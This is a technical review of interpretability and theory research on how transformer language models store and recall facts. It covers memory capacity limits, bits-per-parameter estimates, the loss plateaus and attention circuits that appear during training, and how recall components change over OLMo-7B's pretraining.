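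They then asked how large a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer must be to recall facts from a sequence. Each sequence contains a subject token and a relation token among random noise tokens, and the model must supply the attribute. The model can do this perfectly if the number of either attention weights or MLP weights is roughly proportional to the number of facts, as long as the attention layer is also large enough to pick out the subject and the relation.

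The two alternatives correspond to two designs. In the first, attention heads add the vectors for the subject and the relation, and the MLP layer looks up the sum. The second has no MLP layer. Its heads turn the subject into a blend of all its attributes and the relation into a blend of all its possible answers, and only the correct answer is in both blends. This closely resembles the additive selection that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia, although here the researchers chose the weights themselves and assumed that no two relations share an answer. In trained models of this size, the number of stored facts rose linearly with their total parameter count. On a set of 1,024 facts, attention weights could replace MLP weights, and vice versa, with little loss of accuracy.

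No architecture could do much better. If each of n facts has M equally likely answers, a model with zero loss must store at least n log₂ M bits about them. Nichani and colleagues showed that a version of their linear memory works with only a few bits of precision per weight, so it comes within logarithmic factors of this bound.

### The exact limit for one matrix

The logarithmic factors can be large in practice. The 2024 theorem for the plain sum requires d² to exceed some constant times n(log n)⁴. For 10,000 facts, (ln n)⁴ is about 7,200. Even with a constant of 1, the guarantee would start at about 8,500 dimensions, whereas the estimate above suggests that 1,000 are enough.

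Barnfield and colleagues found the exact threshold for a linear memory with random keys and values:

d² = 2n ln n

If d² is above this value by a fixed proportion, some matrix retrieves all n facts with a probability that approaches 1 as the memory grows. If d² is below it by a fixed proportion, no matrix does, even one designed with full knowledge of the keys and values. The researchers also prove that the plain sum works once d² exceeds 8n ln n, and state that the constant 8 cannot be lowered for this method. For d = 1,000, the formulas give about 13,000 facts for the plain sum and 46,000 for the best possible matrix. Both formulas describe the limit of very large memories, and the researchers conjecture a correction that would raise the second figure somewhat.

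The plain sum falls short because a few facts have an unusually low score for the correct answer and an unusually high score for a wrong one. A better matrix can correct these facts individually. Barnfield and colleagues reserve a small share of the dimensions and use the plain sum to store every fact in the remaining ones. They then identify the facts whose correct answer doesn't score far enough above the wrong ones, and use the reserved dimensions to strengthen only those facts.

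The threshold also implies a capacity in bits. Recording which of n values belongs to each of n keys takes about log₂ n bits per fact, which comes to 0.72 bits per weight at the threshold. The plain sum's capacity is a quarter of that.

These limits assume that the right answer must come first for every key. If a later part of the network can refine the result, the memory only needs to place the answer near the top. Barnfield and colleagues derived a limit for memories trained to meet this weaker goal. If the answer only has to be in the top 1% of candidates, their formula gives a capacity of about 0.12d², or 123,000 facts for d = 1,000, and the fraction of keys that fail approaches zero as the memory grows. Trained models may work in a similar way. Geva and colleagues found in 2023 that the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th before extraction. This is compatible with successful storage,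 but it doesn't establish that the model uses this type of memory.

### Whether training can find such a memory

Gradient descent may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. It finds them easily for the linear memory alone, because a single step on a simple loss produces the plain sum. But a transformer also has to learn which token to look up while learning to store the facts.

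In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied this combined problem. In their task, a special vector marks the one informative token in a sequence of length L. The model must learn to attend to that token and map it to its label, which is different for each of V possible tokens. They analysed three gradient steps, which alternate between the weights that store the mapping and those that direct attention. They used random token vectors and a finite number of training sequences, N, whereas earlier analyses had mostly assumed token vectors at right angles to each other and unlimited data.

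They found that overlapping vectors let a small embedding dimension represent a large vocabulary, but also add noise to the gradients from which the model learns where to attend. For short sequences, the model can learn with close to the minimum number of both parameters and training examples. For long sequences, it needs more of one or the other. For example, when noise from the MLP layer is the main obstacle, N · d · √m has to grow in proportion to V · L², so doubling the sequence length quadruples the required product.

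Any method that uses only gradient information from the untrained model must incur part of this overhead. Ordinary training takes far more than three steps, but Vural and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained the model to a low loss. The result shows that the most compact storage isn't necessarily the easiest to learn, but it comes from an idealised task with one relevant token per sequence, so it doesn't provide numbers for real pretraining.

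### Fact-storing MLPs that a transformer can use

In a transformer, the MLP layer has to recognise distorted keys, because the attention layer that supplies them usually picks up traces of other tokens as well. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, argue that earlier theory overlooked this requirement. They measured a memory by its margin, which is the smallest gap, across the stored facts, between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

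To test how much the margin matters, they trained an attention-only transformer block on a recall task in which random tokens surround the key. They then froze the block and inserted MLP layers of increasing width, trained separately to store the same facts. An MLP layer gives the right answer for every clean key as soon as its margin is above zero, but the complete block was still inaccurate at that point and recalled the facts reliably only when the margin was clearly positive.

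Garcia and colleagues also built MLP layers without training them. They used the gated type common in current models, which multiplies the outputs of two matrices, A and G, entry by entry before applying a third, B:

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx), where B = Σᵢ vᵢ(Akᵢ ⊙ Gkᵢ)ᵀ

A and G are random, and B is the familiar sum of products, with each key replaced by its pattern of neuron activations. ("Hebbian" in the title refers to memories built from such sums.) Multiplying two random projections of the input makes the layer respond approximately to the square of the similarity between keys, which suppresses weak matches. For F facts with random keys and values, the margin is at least

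1 − C√(F log F / md)

for some constant C. The 1 is the signal and the second term is the crosstalk. It follows that W parameters can store a number of facts proportional to W / log W, which is the best possible rate if every fact has its own answer and every weight holds a fixed number of bits.

Vectors in real language models cluster instead of being random, so similar subjects have similar keys. Garcia and colleagues extended their bound to arbitrary vectors and found that clustering reduces the margin through four factors, including how much the keys overlap and how crowded the values are. A refined version of their layers, which adapts to the data, needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the 2024 MLP construction to store the same number of facts, and 15 to 63 times fewer when the layers had to work inside a transformer. MLP layers trained by gradient descent still stored more facts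 than the constructed ones.

The constructed layers work inside a transformer, so the researchers could change facts by replacing the whole MLP layer with one that stored a new set. This changed the intended facts almost perfectly without disturbing the others, whereas the best earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when changing 10% of the facts. The researchers call this a proof of concept. The MLP layers of a pretrained model also contribute to grammar and much else, so a replacement that stored only facts would remove those functions.

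The claim in the paper's title is true in a narrow sense. Garcia and colleagues proved that any MLP can be rewritten as a memory of this form over a set of examples, after a correction for how its neurons' activations vary together. But the stored values in this rewriting are the MLP's own outputs, so the rewriting also applies to an untrained layer, provided the correction is mathematically possible. It is useful for analysis but isn't evidence of how a trained model organises its facts.

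### Counting the bits in a trained model

Theory describes how capacity grows with size, but researchers have to train language models to measure their actual capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with invented biographies in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, a 2024 paper in their series.

The first step is to add up the no-knowledge baselines of a person's attributes, which total about 47.6 bits per person. The birth date (67,200 possibilities) contributes 16.0 bits, the birth city (200) 7.6, the university (300) 8.2, the major (100) 6.6, the employer (263) 8.0, and the choice between two pronouns 1. The city of work adds nothing, since the employer determines it.

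They then subtracted the model's attribute loss, here added up over the attributes instead of averaged. If the total for one person is 10 bits, the model gets credit for 37.6. It also gets credit for having learned which of 160 million possible names occur in the data. With all losses in bits, the capacity ratio for N people and P parameters is

R = N × [(log₂ 160,000,000 − name loss) + (47.6 − attribute loss)] / P

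Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a closely related quantity is a lower bound on the amount of information in the weights. Like the attribute loss, the ratio counts partial knowledge.

Researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people, showing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. The best models at each scale stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Models that needed to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned their data almost perfectly. The number of bits stored per parameter hardly depended on the network's depth or width. It also stayed at 2 or above on a second type of data, in which the researchers widely varied the number of attributes, the length of the values and the number of possible values.

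A model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 24 million parameters to hold the attributes of a million people (47.6 million bits). Learning which names occur adds about 7.3 bits per person and raises the total to roughly 27 million parameters.

The measured capacity of 2 bits per weight is well above the 0.72 bits per weight implied by the threshold for a single linear matrix. The two figures are compatible because the threshold applies to fixed random vectors and doesn't count partial knowledge, whereas a transformer can train its embeddings and has several non-linear layers.

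Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. The 14 billion figure assumes that the model uses its whole capacity for facts it has seen often enough. The comparison assumes that those sources, about 20 billion words of text, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe but did not measure.

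### Exposures, precision and architecture

The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies when models see each fact 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter, so storing the facts about the million people, names included, would take about 55 million parameters. Both figures come from training data containing only useful biographies, and large amounts of useless text can lower them sharply.

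Allen-Zhu and Li tested how numerical precision affects capacity by training models with 16-bit numbers and then rounding the weights. Rounding to 8 bits per weight left capacity almost unchanged, so the models stored about a quarter of the information that such weights could hold. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, but this result applies to one method of rounding a finished model. When Lu and Zhang instead trained models at low precision, the main effect was to increase the number of exposures required.

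Mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative MLP blocks and use only a few for each token, can also store facts in most of their weights. A model with 32 experts per layer used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Its capacity per parameter, counting all of them, was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower after 100.

Using the same weights several times seems to add no storage. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) passed each token through the same stack of layers repeatedly. This improved the models' ability to combine facts, but they stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without the repetition. Storage capacity thus appears to depend on the number of separate weights, not on the amount of computation per token.

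Other design choices mattered mainly when training was short. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the LLaMA and Mistral architectures stored about as much per parameter as GPT-2, and so did a GPT-2 without any MLP layers. Attention weights can therefore store facts efficiently without MLP layers, although this doesn't show how an ordinary model divides facts between the two. After only 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

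The LLaMA and Mistral architectures also stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2 after 100 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li traced most of this difference to gated MLP layers, which they describe as less stable and slower to train. The difference largely disappeared with more exposures, so gating seems to affect how quickly a model learns facts, not how many its weights can represent. Allen-Zhu's later paper in the series, *Architecture Design and the Magic of Canon Layers* (2025), reports that adding small components that mix the vectors of neighbouring tokens can recover some of the loss. It also reports that models stored about 40% more after 100 exposures when standard attention was replaced with linear alternatives, which need less computation.

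Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for where facts are stored. In models close to their maximum capacity, removing the last layer could destroy a much larger share of the knowledge than the layer's share of the network. They compare this to a safe with several combination locks, where losing one number prevents access. The result is preliminary, and they left the experiment out of the paper, but it is consistent with the finding from editing experiments that a fact doesn't have a single location.

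### From small models to large ones

Another frequently cited capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter, which Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated for GPT-style models. They measured unintended memorization, which is the information a model retains about its particular training data as opposed to general patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li's 2-bit estimate counts only names and attributes. A model can retain details of its training text that aren't usable facts, so the two estimates aren't bounds on the same quantity, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) presents the 3.6-bit figure as a refinement of the 2-bit one and combines them into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

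Li used the number of facts a model can recall to estimate its parameter count when the developer doesn't disclose it. If a fact takes a certain number of bits, a model that stores many unrelated facts must have at least enough weights to hold them. A founding year between 1500 and 2025, for example, takes about 9 bits. Li assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, including ones asking for the founding years of little-known institutions or the research field of a computer scientist with few citations.

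Across 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Estimates of model size from accuracy are coarse. When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. For a new model, the 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. The method will also underestimate the size of a model that refuses to answer obscure questions.

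Two of the results agree with the experiments on small models. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active for each token. Among 100 open models, newer ones did not store detectably more facts than older ones of the same size, although scores on other benchmarks had risen quickly. If facts take up a fixed amount of space, better training methods cannot compress facts the way these methods seem to compress skills.

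The correlation with model size is weaker evidence for a capacity limit than it looks. Li removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly but a stronger one answered wrongly, which builds part of the correlation into the test. Larger models also tend to train on more text, so they see rare facts more often. A small model may miss an obscure question because it lacks capacity, or because it has not seen the fact often enough to store it.

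## How the recall circuit forms in controlled training runs

A trained model builds up a subject's attributes at the end of the subject's name, and attention heads later carry the requested attribute to the position where the model predicts the answer. Gradient descent has to produce both parts, but the stored attributes don't improve any prediction until a head reads from that position, and a head that reads from it doesn't help until the attributes are there.

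To study how training gets past this difficulty, Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on synthetic biographies and tracked them from the first update. Public checkpoints of large models are poorly suited to this, because those models learn thousands of other things at the same time.

### Three phases

Their standard model is a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. They trained it for 16,000 updates on batches of 128 biographies. With a population of 64,000, each person appeared about 32 times. Every biography gave the attributes in a random order. During training, they regularly measured the attribute loss on wordings held back for each person.

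In a very short first phase, the model learned which values each attribute can take and how often they occur, which brought the loss down to the no-knowledge baseline. The loss stayed there, sometimes for much of the run, with attribute accuracy close to zero. It then fell below the baseline, and accuracy rose gradually as the model learned about individuals.

As the number of people increased from 4,000 to 256,000, the plateau lengthened almost in proportion. With a fixed batch size, doubling the number of people doubles the average number of updates between appearances of the same person. The model therefore needs roughly the same number of exposures per person to leave the plateau, however many people there are.

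The three phases also appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and population sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network, which passes information along the text without attention. Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size.

All these runs used a single task, in which nothing competes with recall. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that models trained on ordinary text go through similar plateaus for individual skills, but that the average loss hides them. Results from much larger models offer some indirect support. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how models learn to compare two entities, and reports the same phases in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on natural text. But comparing entities is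 a different task from recalling an attribute, so this doesn't show that recall follows the same course.

### Answering from the relation alone

The level of the plateau reflects how often the model sees each kind of regularity. Every biography contains a sentence about the person's university, and the wording alone narrows the answer to 200 possibilities. Each person, however, appears in only one biography out of 64,000. The model therefore gets far more training on which answers are possible for a relation than on which answer goes with a particular person.

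Nichani and colleagues proved that learning can proceed in this order on their recall task, in which noise tokens surround the subject and the relation. They analysed gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) in a simplified model with one attention head and no softmax in its attention. If there are many more subjects than relations, and enough different noise tokens, the weights for relations grow while those for subjects and noise stay close to zero. At some point in this stage, the model's output nearly matches the distribution of answers given the relation alone. For the capital of France, for example, it spreads its probability over the capitals of all countries. As training continues, the loss eventually approaches zero.

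They also trained this model on 16 subjects and 4 relations with 8 possible answers each (32 in total). The loss started at log₂ 32 = 5 bits, stopped for a while at log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is the no-knowledge baseline for this task, and then fell to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for this many relations and answers, so the relation-only stage can occur well outside the conditions of the proof. A standard softmax attention head with random token vectors went through a similar stage.

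In these experiments a single token expresses the relation, which makes the relation unusually easy to find. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) removed this simplification in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* by placing 80 filler tokens between subject and attribute. Only the statistical pattern of the filler indicated which of eight attribute types would follow. Their two-layer transformer still learned to predict an attribute of the right type before it learned to predict the exact attribute. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports similar learning in stages in another synthetic set-up.

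*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) compares a checkpoint from the plateau with one saved after the model had learned the facts. During the plateau, the model's answers to prompts with the same template were concentrated on fewer values than at the later checkpoint, which suggests that it was relying on the template instead of the name. According to the paper's theory, learning from template tokens has converged by then, while learning from subject tokens has only begun.

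### Training with another model's attention

The loss hardly changes during the plateau, but the network does. Zucchet and colleagues showed this with an experiment they call attention patching. An attention pattern is the set of weights with which each position reads from earlier ones. The experiment tests how useful the patterns from different stages of training are to a model that has yet to learn anything else:

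1. The researchers trained a reference model in the usual way and saved copies of it at several stages, including steps 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000.
2. They started a new model from the same initial weights as the reference model.
3. For each batch, they also ran the text through one of the saved copies. In every layer, the new model used the copy's attention patterns in place of its own. The copy itself did not learn.
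4. The new model learned everything else as usual, including its embeddings, its MLP layers and the matrices that determine what each head copies.
5. They repeated this with copies from other stages and compared how quickly the new models learned.

The new model had no plateau when it was given attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from during the plateau were more useful the later they came, and most of this improvement occurred during the plateau. The reference model was therefore learning where to attend while its attribute loss was flat.

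The patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception: they were worse than those of an untrained model. Untrained attention is close to uniform, so the name gets about as much attention as any other token. In the first phase, the model learns to predict an attribute from its type, and attention shifts to the words that express the type. A new model that has to use these patterns therefore gets less information from the name than it would with uniform attention.

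The reference model's attention patterns agree with this explanation. At the position that predicts the first token of an attribute, attention to the name was low in the first phase and rose throughout the plateau. Another part of the recall circuit appeared much earlier, within a few hundred updates. In the first layer, the last token of a name attended strongly to the name's other tokens, which is necessary for the model to combine them. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that this early start is specific to their data, in which knowing the full name helps predict which template comes next.

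These measurements are only indirect evidence that an extraction circuit forms during the plateau. A head can attend strongly to a name and still have no effect if what it copies is close to zero. The researchers also left out the part of the circuit that carries information about the relation. Patching is stronger evidence because it is an intervention, but it replaces the attention patterns of all heads in all layers at once, so it can't show which heads matter.

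Patching could also leak answers to the new model, because a fully trained copy knows the people in each batch and its attention might vary with their attributes. But leakage can hardly explain why copies taken during the plateau became steadily more useful, since those copies knew almost nothing about individuals.

Work on other tasks also points to attention as the bottleneck. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list and give the remainder after division by 17. This task also has a plateau, and the ideal attention pattern is known. The share of attention on the right positions began to rise while the loss was still nearly flat. Multiplying the attention to those positions by 10 from the start made the model learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it learn later. The researchers also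 retrained the model with some parts fixed at their final values. Fixing the attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but fixing the MLP layer did not.

*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) reports a related result for modular addition. Steering a model towards attention patterns learned by another model sped up training nearly as much as steering it towards the ideal pattern. The delay in modular addition has a different cause than the plateau in the biography experiments, during which the model is still making large errors. In modular addition, the MLP layer first memorizes the training examples, which leaves almost no error for the attention weights to learn from.

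### How errors reach the name

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to credit assignment, the problem of getting the error signal from a wrong prediction to the weights that could correct it. Suppose the model assigns a low probability to Anya Forger's university. The weights that should store the university act on the vector at "Forger", but the error arises at a later position, where the model predicts the answer. In a transformer, the signal can travel back to "Forger" only through attention.

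For a single head at the answer position, the output is

o = Σⱼ αⱼ V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j, αⱼ is the attention weight on it, and V is the matrix that the head applies to what it reads. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to o, the signal that flows back to position j through this sum is

αⱼ Vᵀg

The signal at the name is therefore proportional to the attention that the name receives. If 100 tokens share the attention equally, "Forger" gets a weight of 0.01, and nearly all of the signal goes to tokens that have nothing to do with her university. If the head puts half its attention on "Forger", the signal there is 50 times stronger. The weights that process the name can then learn the association much faster. (A full calculation also includes the effect of xⱼ on the attention weights themselves.)

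Weights outside the MLP layers can also store facts, as in the attention-only models of the capacity experiments. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes an 8-layer transformer without any MLP layers, trained on very similar biographies until it recalled every fact perfectly. The original version of the argument is therefore too narrow, because it requires the signal to reach the MLP layers. The argument still applies if we replace "MLP layers" with "whatever weights process the name".

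The recurrent network also has a plateau but no attention patterns, so the explanation has to be extended to cover it. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the same problem arises because any network has to learn how to move information between positions. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the patching experiment on the recurrent network. Its plateau could also mean that the cause has less to do with attention than they suppose.

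### Too little data or too small a gradient

Zucchet and colleagues consider two other explanations. One is statistical. A single biography isn't enough to establish that a person is always paired with the same university, so the model may need to see several biographies of the same person before it has evidence that attributes are specific to individuals. The researchers point out that the near-proportional growth of the plateau supports this explanation, because it implies a roughly constant number of exposures per person.

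The other explanation is that the model is near a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero although some directions lead to a lower loss. The gradient is small near such a point, so training moves slowly even if the data contain all the necessary information. A model that answers from the relation alone is in a similar position. Attending a little more to names barely helps while the name vectors contain almost no useful attributes, and storing a little more about each person barely helps while attention to names is weak. The loss falls appreciably only when both have changed.

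*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) supports this picture in a different task, predicting a token from several preceding ones. It finds that solutions using fewer of the preceding tokens are near-stationary points, and that plateaus in training correspond to them. Answering from the relation while ignoring the name is a similar partial solution.

Simplified models also show that a plateau doesn't require a shortage of data. Nichani and colleagues analysed the loss averaged over all possible sequences, which eliminates sampling error, and still found the relation-only stage. The patching experiment is also evidence against the simplest statistical explanation, that a model must see many biographies before it can learn a person's attributes. If that were true, imposing better attention would not have removed the plateau. A more limited statistical explanation is still possible.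 The reference model may have needed repeated exposures to learn that names matter, and patching in its attention patterns may have transferred what it learned.

The credit-assignment argument and the saddle-point explanation are compatible, since weak attention to names is a reason for the gradient to be small. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out this interaction in a toy model. Each input is a sequence of L random vectors with d entries, and the target is a fixed matrix multiplied by the last vector. The model has to learn this matrix and also learn to attend only to the last position. Its progress depends on two numbers that both start at zero: w measures how far the model's matrix has moved towards the right one, and Δa is the difference between the attention score of the last position and that of any other. Near the start of training,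 they change at these rates:

rate of change of w ≈ (1 + Δa) / (L√d)

rate of change of Δa ≈ w / (L√d)

At the start, w grows slowly and Δa does not grow at all. As w increases, attention begins to shift, which speeds up the growth of w. With time measured in units of L√d, the equations give w ≈ 0.1 and Δa ≈ 0.005 after a tenth of a unit, and w ≈ 1.2 and Δa ≈ 0.5 after one unit. From then on, w and Δa accelerate each other, and the loss drops sharply. The length of the plateau is proportional to L√d · log(L√d).

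This result complicates the biography experiments' conclusion that attention circuits form before the model stores facts. In the toy model, attention can't improve until the weights that store the mapping have begun to learn. Vural and colleagues use the same order in their three gradient steps. When all trainable weights are zero, the output doesn't depend on attention, so the gradient for the attention weights is also zero. A small first update to the storage weights weakly encodes the associations, which then makes a large update to attention possible.

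The two findings are compatible if storage begins first but stays weak until attention improves. Patching shows that poor attention delays learning in the biography task, but not that attention changes first, so the model may learn something about individuals early in the plateau. In slides about their biography experiments, Zucchet and colleagues conclude that a model forgets the data it sees early in the plateau. Even if the model retains none of those facts, training on them still helps build the circuit.

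The toy model also weakens the case for the statistical explanation. Even if the only obstacle is a small gradient, more people should lengthen the plateau, because each person contributes a smaller share of the gradient. The exact rate of growth is hard to interpret. In the toy model, the plateau grows with the square root of d, which measures how much there is to learn about the mapping. In a two-layer transformer trained on a more realistic version of the task, the plateau grew with d to the power of 1.29, and such exponents depended on the optimizer, the architecture and details of the task. Near-proportional growth with the population is therefore compatible with either explanation, as is the finding that the plateau in the biography task is shorter when some people appear more often than others.

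If the two parts depend on each other, having the facts in place should also make it easier to learn where to attend. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*. They gave a one-layer transformer an MLP layer that already stored a set of facts, then trained its attention to infer a relation from two examples and apply it to a third subject. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. Gopalani and Hu, however, still saw the plateau when they supplied the finished MLP layer. The results aren't directly comparable, because the first is about how many examples training needs and the second is about how many updates it needs, and the tasks are very different. So far, the evidence that ready-made attention speeds up learning is more consistent than the evidence for ready-made storage.

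### Confident answers about unknown people

When the model leaves the plateau, it also starts to give confident wrong answers about people it has never seen. Zucchet and colleagues tested this on 16,000 held-out people, whose names and attributes came from the same lists as the training population's. The best possible loss on these people is the no-knowledge baseline. Shortly after the plateau, the loss on them rose above that baseline, while the loss on people in the training data fell below it.

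A loss above the baseline is a sign of overconfidence. For universities, the baseline is 7.6 bits. If the model gives one arbitrary university half the probability and spreads the rest evenly over the others, its average loss is 8.6 bits. If it gives that university 99%, the average loss is 14.2 bits. In the last case, the model will rarely be right, but its answers will sound as certain as if it had learned the person's university.

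Nichani and colleagues also use the word "hallucination", but for the earlier stage in which the model answers from the relation alone. A model at that stage may well name the wrong capital, but its probabilities accurately reflect that it hasn't learned the country's capital. The overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues measured begins only after that stage, when the model starts to use the subject's name.

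The theory of associative memories suggests why the two developments coincide. A weight matrix returns an output for any input vector, even one it has never stored. For an unfamiliar name, the output is entirely crosstalk from other people's facts, and some answers will score higher than others by chance. During the plateau, this crosstalk has little effect because the answer hardly depends on the name. It begins to affect the answer once attention brings information from the name to the answer position.

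The training data also never penalise the model for being confident about people it has not encountered. Every biography describes someone from the same population, and by the end of the plateau the model has already encountered most of these people several times, so confident answers based on the name lower the training loss. Ordinary text, by contrast, constantly introduces new people. A model trained on it might learn to be more cautious, so the sharp onset in these experiments may not carry over to real pretraining.

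The model was still less confident about people absent from its training data than about people in it. On average, it gave its top answer a lower probability and spread the rest more widely. Its output therefore contains some information about whether a person was in the training data, although these averages don't show how reliable that information is for a single answer. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the gap might narrow as the number of people in the training data grows. If the number of neurons stays the same, the vectors for different names have to lie closer together, which would make unfamiliar names harder to distinguish from familiar ones. They did not test this systematically.

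## How recall components change over a real pretraining run

In the small biography models, attention patterns became more useful throughout the plateau, before the models knew much about individuals. Looking for the same sequence in a large model takes a lot of compute, because causal tracing needs many runs of the model for each prompt, and researchers would have to repeat it at dozens of checkpoints. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed the components of OLMo-7B through pretraining with a method that needs less compute.

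OLMo-7B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 1,024 heads. The researchers compared 40 snapshots, taken every 5,000 updates between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens of training (their charts show 39), with the final model, which had seen 2.7 trillion tokens. They tested the model on 160 facts from ten relations, with one prompt template per relation. For three relations, the answer is a person (a book's author, a film's director or a company's head). They call the other seven location-based, although these include languages and sports as well as cities and countries.

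### Tracing information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) introduced the tracing method. It starts from the final vector at the position where the model predicts the next token. This vector is a sum of contributions, and the method keeps those that make up a large enough share of it. It then repeats this step for the vectors that fed into those contributions, until it reaches the input tokens. The components that remain form the circuit for that prediction.

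If z is one of the contributions to a vector y, its share depends on how close it is to the whole sum:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each contribution's share is its proximity divided by the total proximity of all contributions. For example, suppose y = (3, 1) is the sum of the contributions (3, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their proximities are 4, 1 and 0, so their shares are 80%, 20% and 0%.

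The method needs only one run of the model per prompt. Ferrando and Voita report that it took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on interventions. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered most of the heads that earlier researchers had found by intervening on two simple tasks, along with several heads that were active whether or not the prompt required the task. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses both types of method to study multilingual language modelling, also notes that flow routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components. Because the method disables nothing, backup components don't become active and confuse the results.

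But these shares don't measure causal effects. In the example, the third contribution has a share of zero, yet removing it would change the sum to (4, 1). The shares also measure contributions to the whole vector rather than to the score for "Ottawa", so a head can have a large share because it signals that a place name comes next. Hakimi and colleagues considered interventions to require too much compute for 40 snapshots of a model this size. Their circuits therefore list components that may matter for recall, but the study didn't test whether the model needs them.

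### Sorting components into roles

Hakimi and colleagues traced a circuit for each token in sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They then calculated how often each component appeared in the circuits for four sets of tokens:

| Role | Tokens considered | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| General | All tokens in the sentence | All facts |
| Entity | Subject and answer | All facts |
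| Relation-answer | Answer | Facts with the same relation |
| Fact-answer | Answer | One fact |

An attention head has a role if it appears in the circuits for more than 10% of the relevant tokens. If it qualifies for several roles, it gets the one highest in the table. If it qualifies for none, it counts as deactivated. The threshold for MLP layers is 90%. An MLP layer enters the calculation as a single large block, so it usually has a much larger share than any one head.

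The role names can be misleading, because the general heads may include attribute-extraction heads. "Ottawa" is one of seven words in the example sentence, so a head that helped to predict the answer to every fact, and did nothing else, would score about 14% on sentences of this length and count as general.

The fact-answer role is narrow. If a relation has 17 facts with one-token answers, a head that appears in the circuits for two of those answers scores 12% for the relation and counts as a relation-answer head. A fact-answer head can therefore appear in only one of the 17 circuits, so a small change in a single circuit can move a head into or out of the group.

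### What changed in OLMo-7B

The number of heads with a role rose from 113 at the first snapshot to 423 in the final model, or from 11% to 41% of all heads:

| Role | First snapshot | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 |

The remaining 13 in the final model were entity heads. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model relies on general heads at first and develops specialised ones later. They also found that general heads were the most stable. From one snapshot to the next, general heads kept their role 95% of the time, relation-answer heads 72% and fact-answer heads 48%. Fact-answer heads became deactivated 29% of the time.

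The paper measures longer-term change by the overlap between two sets of heads, defined as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For fact-answer heads, the overlap between the last snapshot and the final model was only about 0.2. If each set had 99 heads, they would share 33, compared with about 10 if both sets were chosen at random. The low overlap is compatible with slow change because the model processed 1.9 trillion tokens, more than two thirds of its training, between the two, although the paper describes the snapshot as the one just before the final model.

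New heads can also take over without changing how recall works. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* cites work by Tigges and colleagues in which a circuit's heads changed during training while its algorithm stayed the same.

The MLP layers were steadier. Most were general in the early snapshots, and many moved to the relation-answer role at around 146 to 167 billion tokens. From the middle of the network upwards, they almost never changed roles. A general layer can move to the relation-answer role simply by dropping out of the circuits for other words, so the move doesn't necessarily mean that the layer began to specialise in recall. It may have contributed just as much to the answers before.

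Hakimi and colleagues suggest that MLP layers could provide a stable base for more adaptable attention heads. They also warn that the high threshold and the size of an MLP layer may make the layer look more stable than it is. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and training could rewrite every fact stored in them without changing the layer's role.

### Places before people

Hakimi and colleagues counted the model as correct if its top prediction was the first token of the answer. Accuracy first reached 80% after about 104 billion training tokens on the location-based relations and after about 293 billion on the person relations. The official-language relation was the first to reach 100%, at 83 billion tokens.

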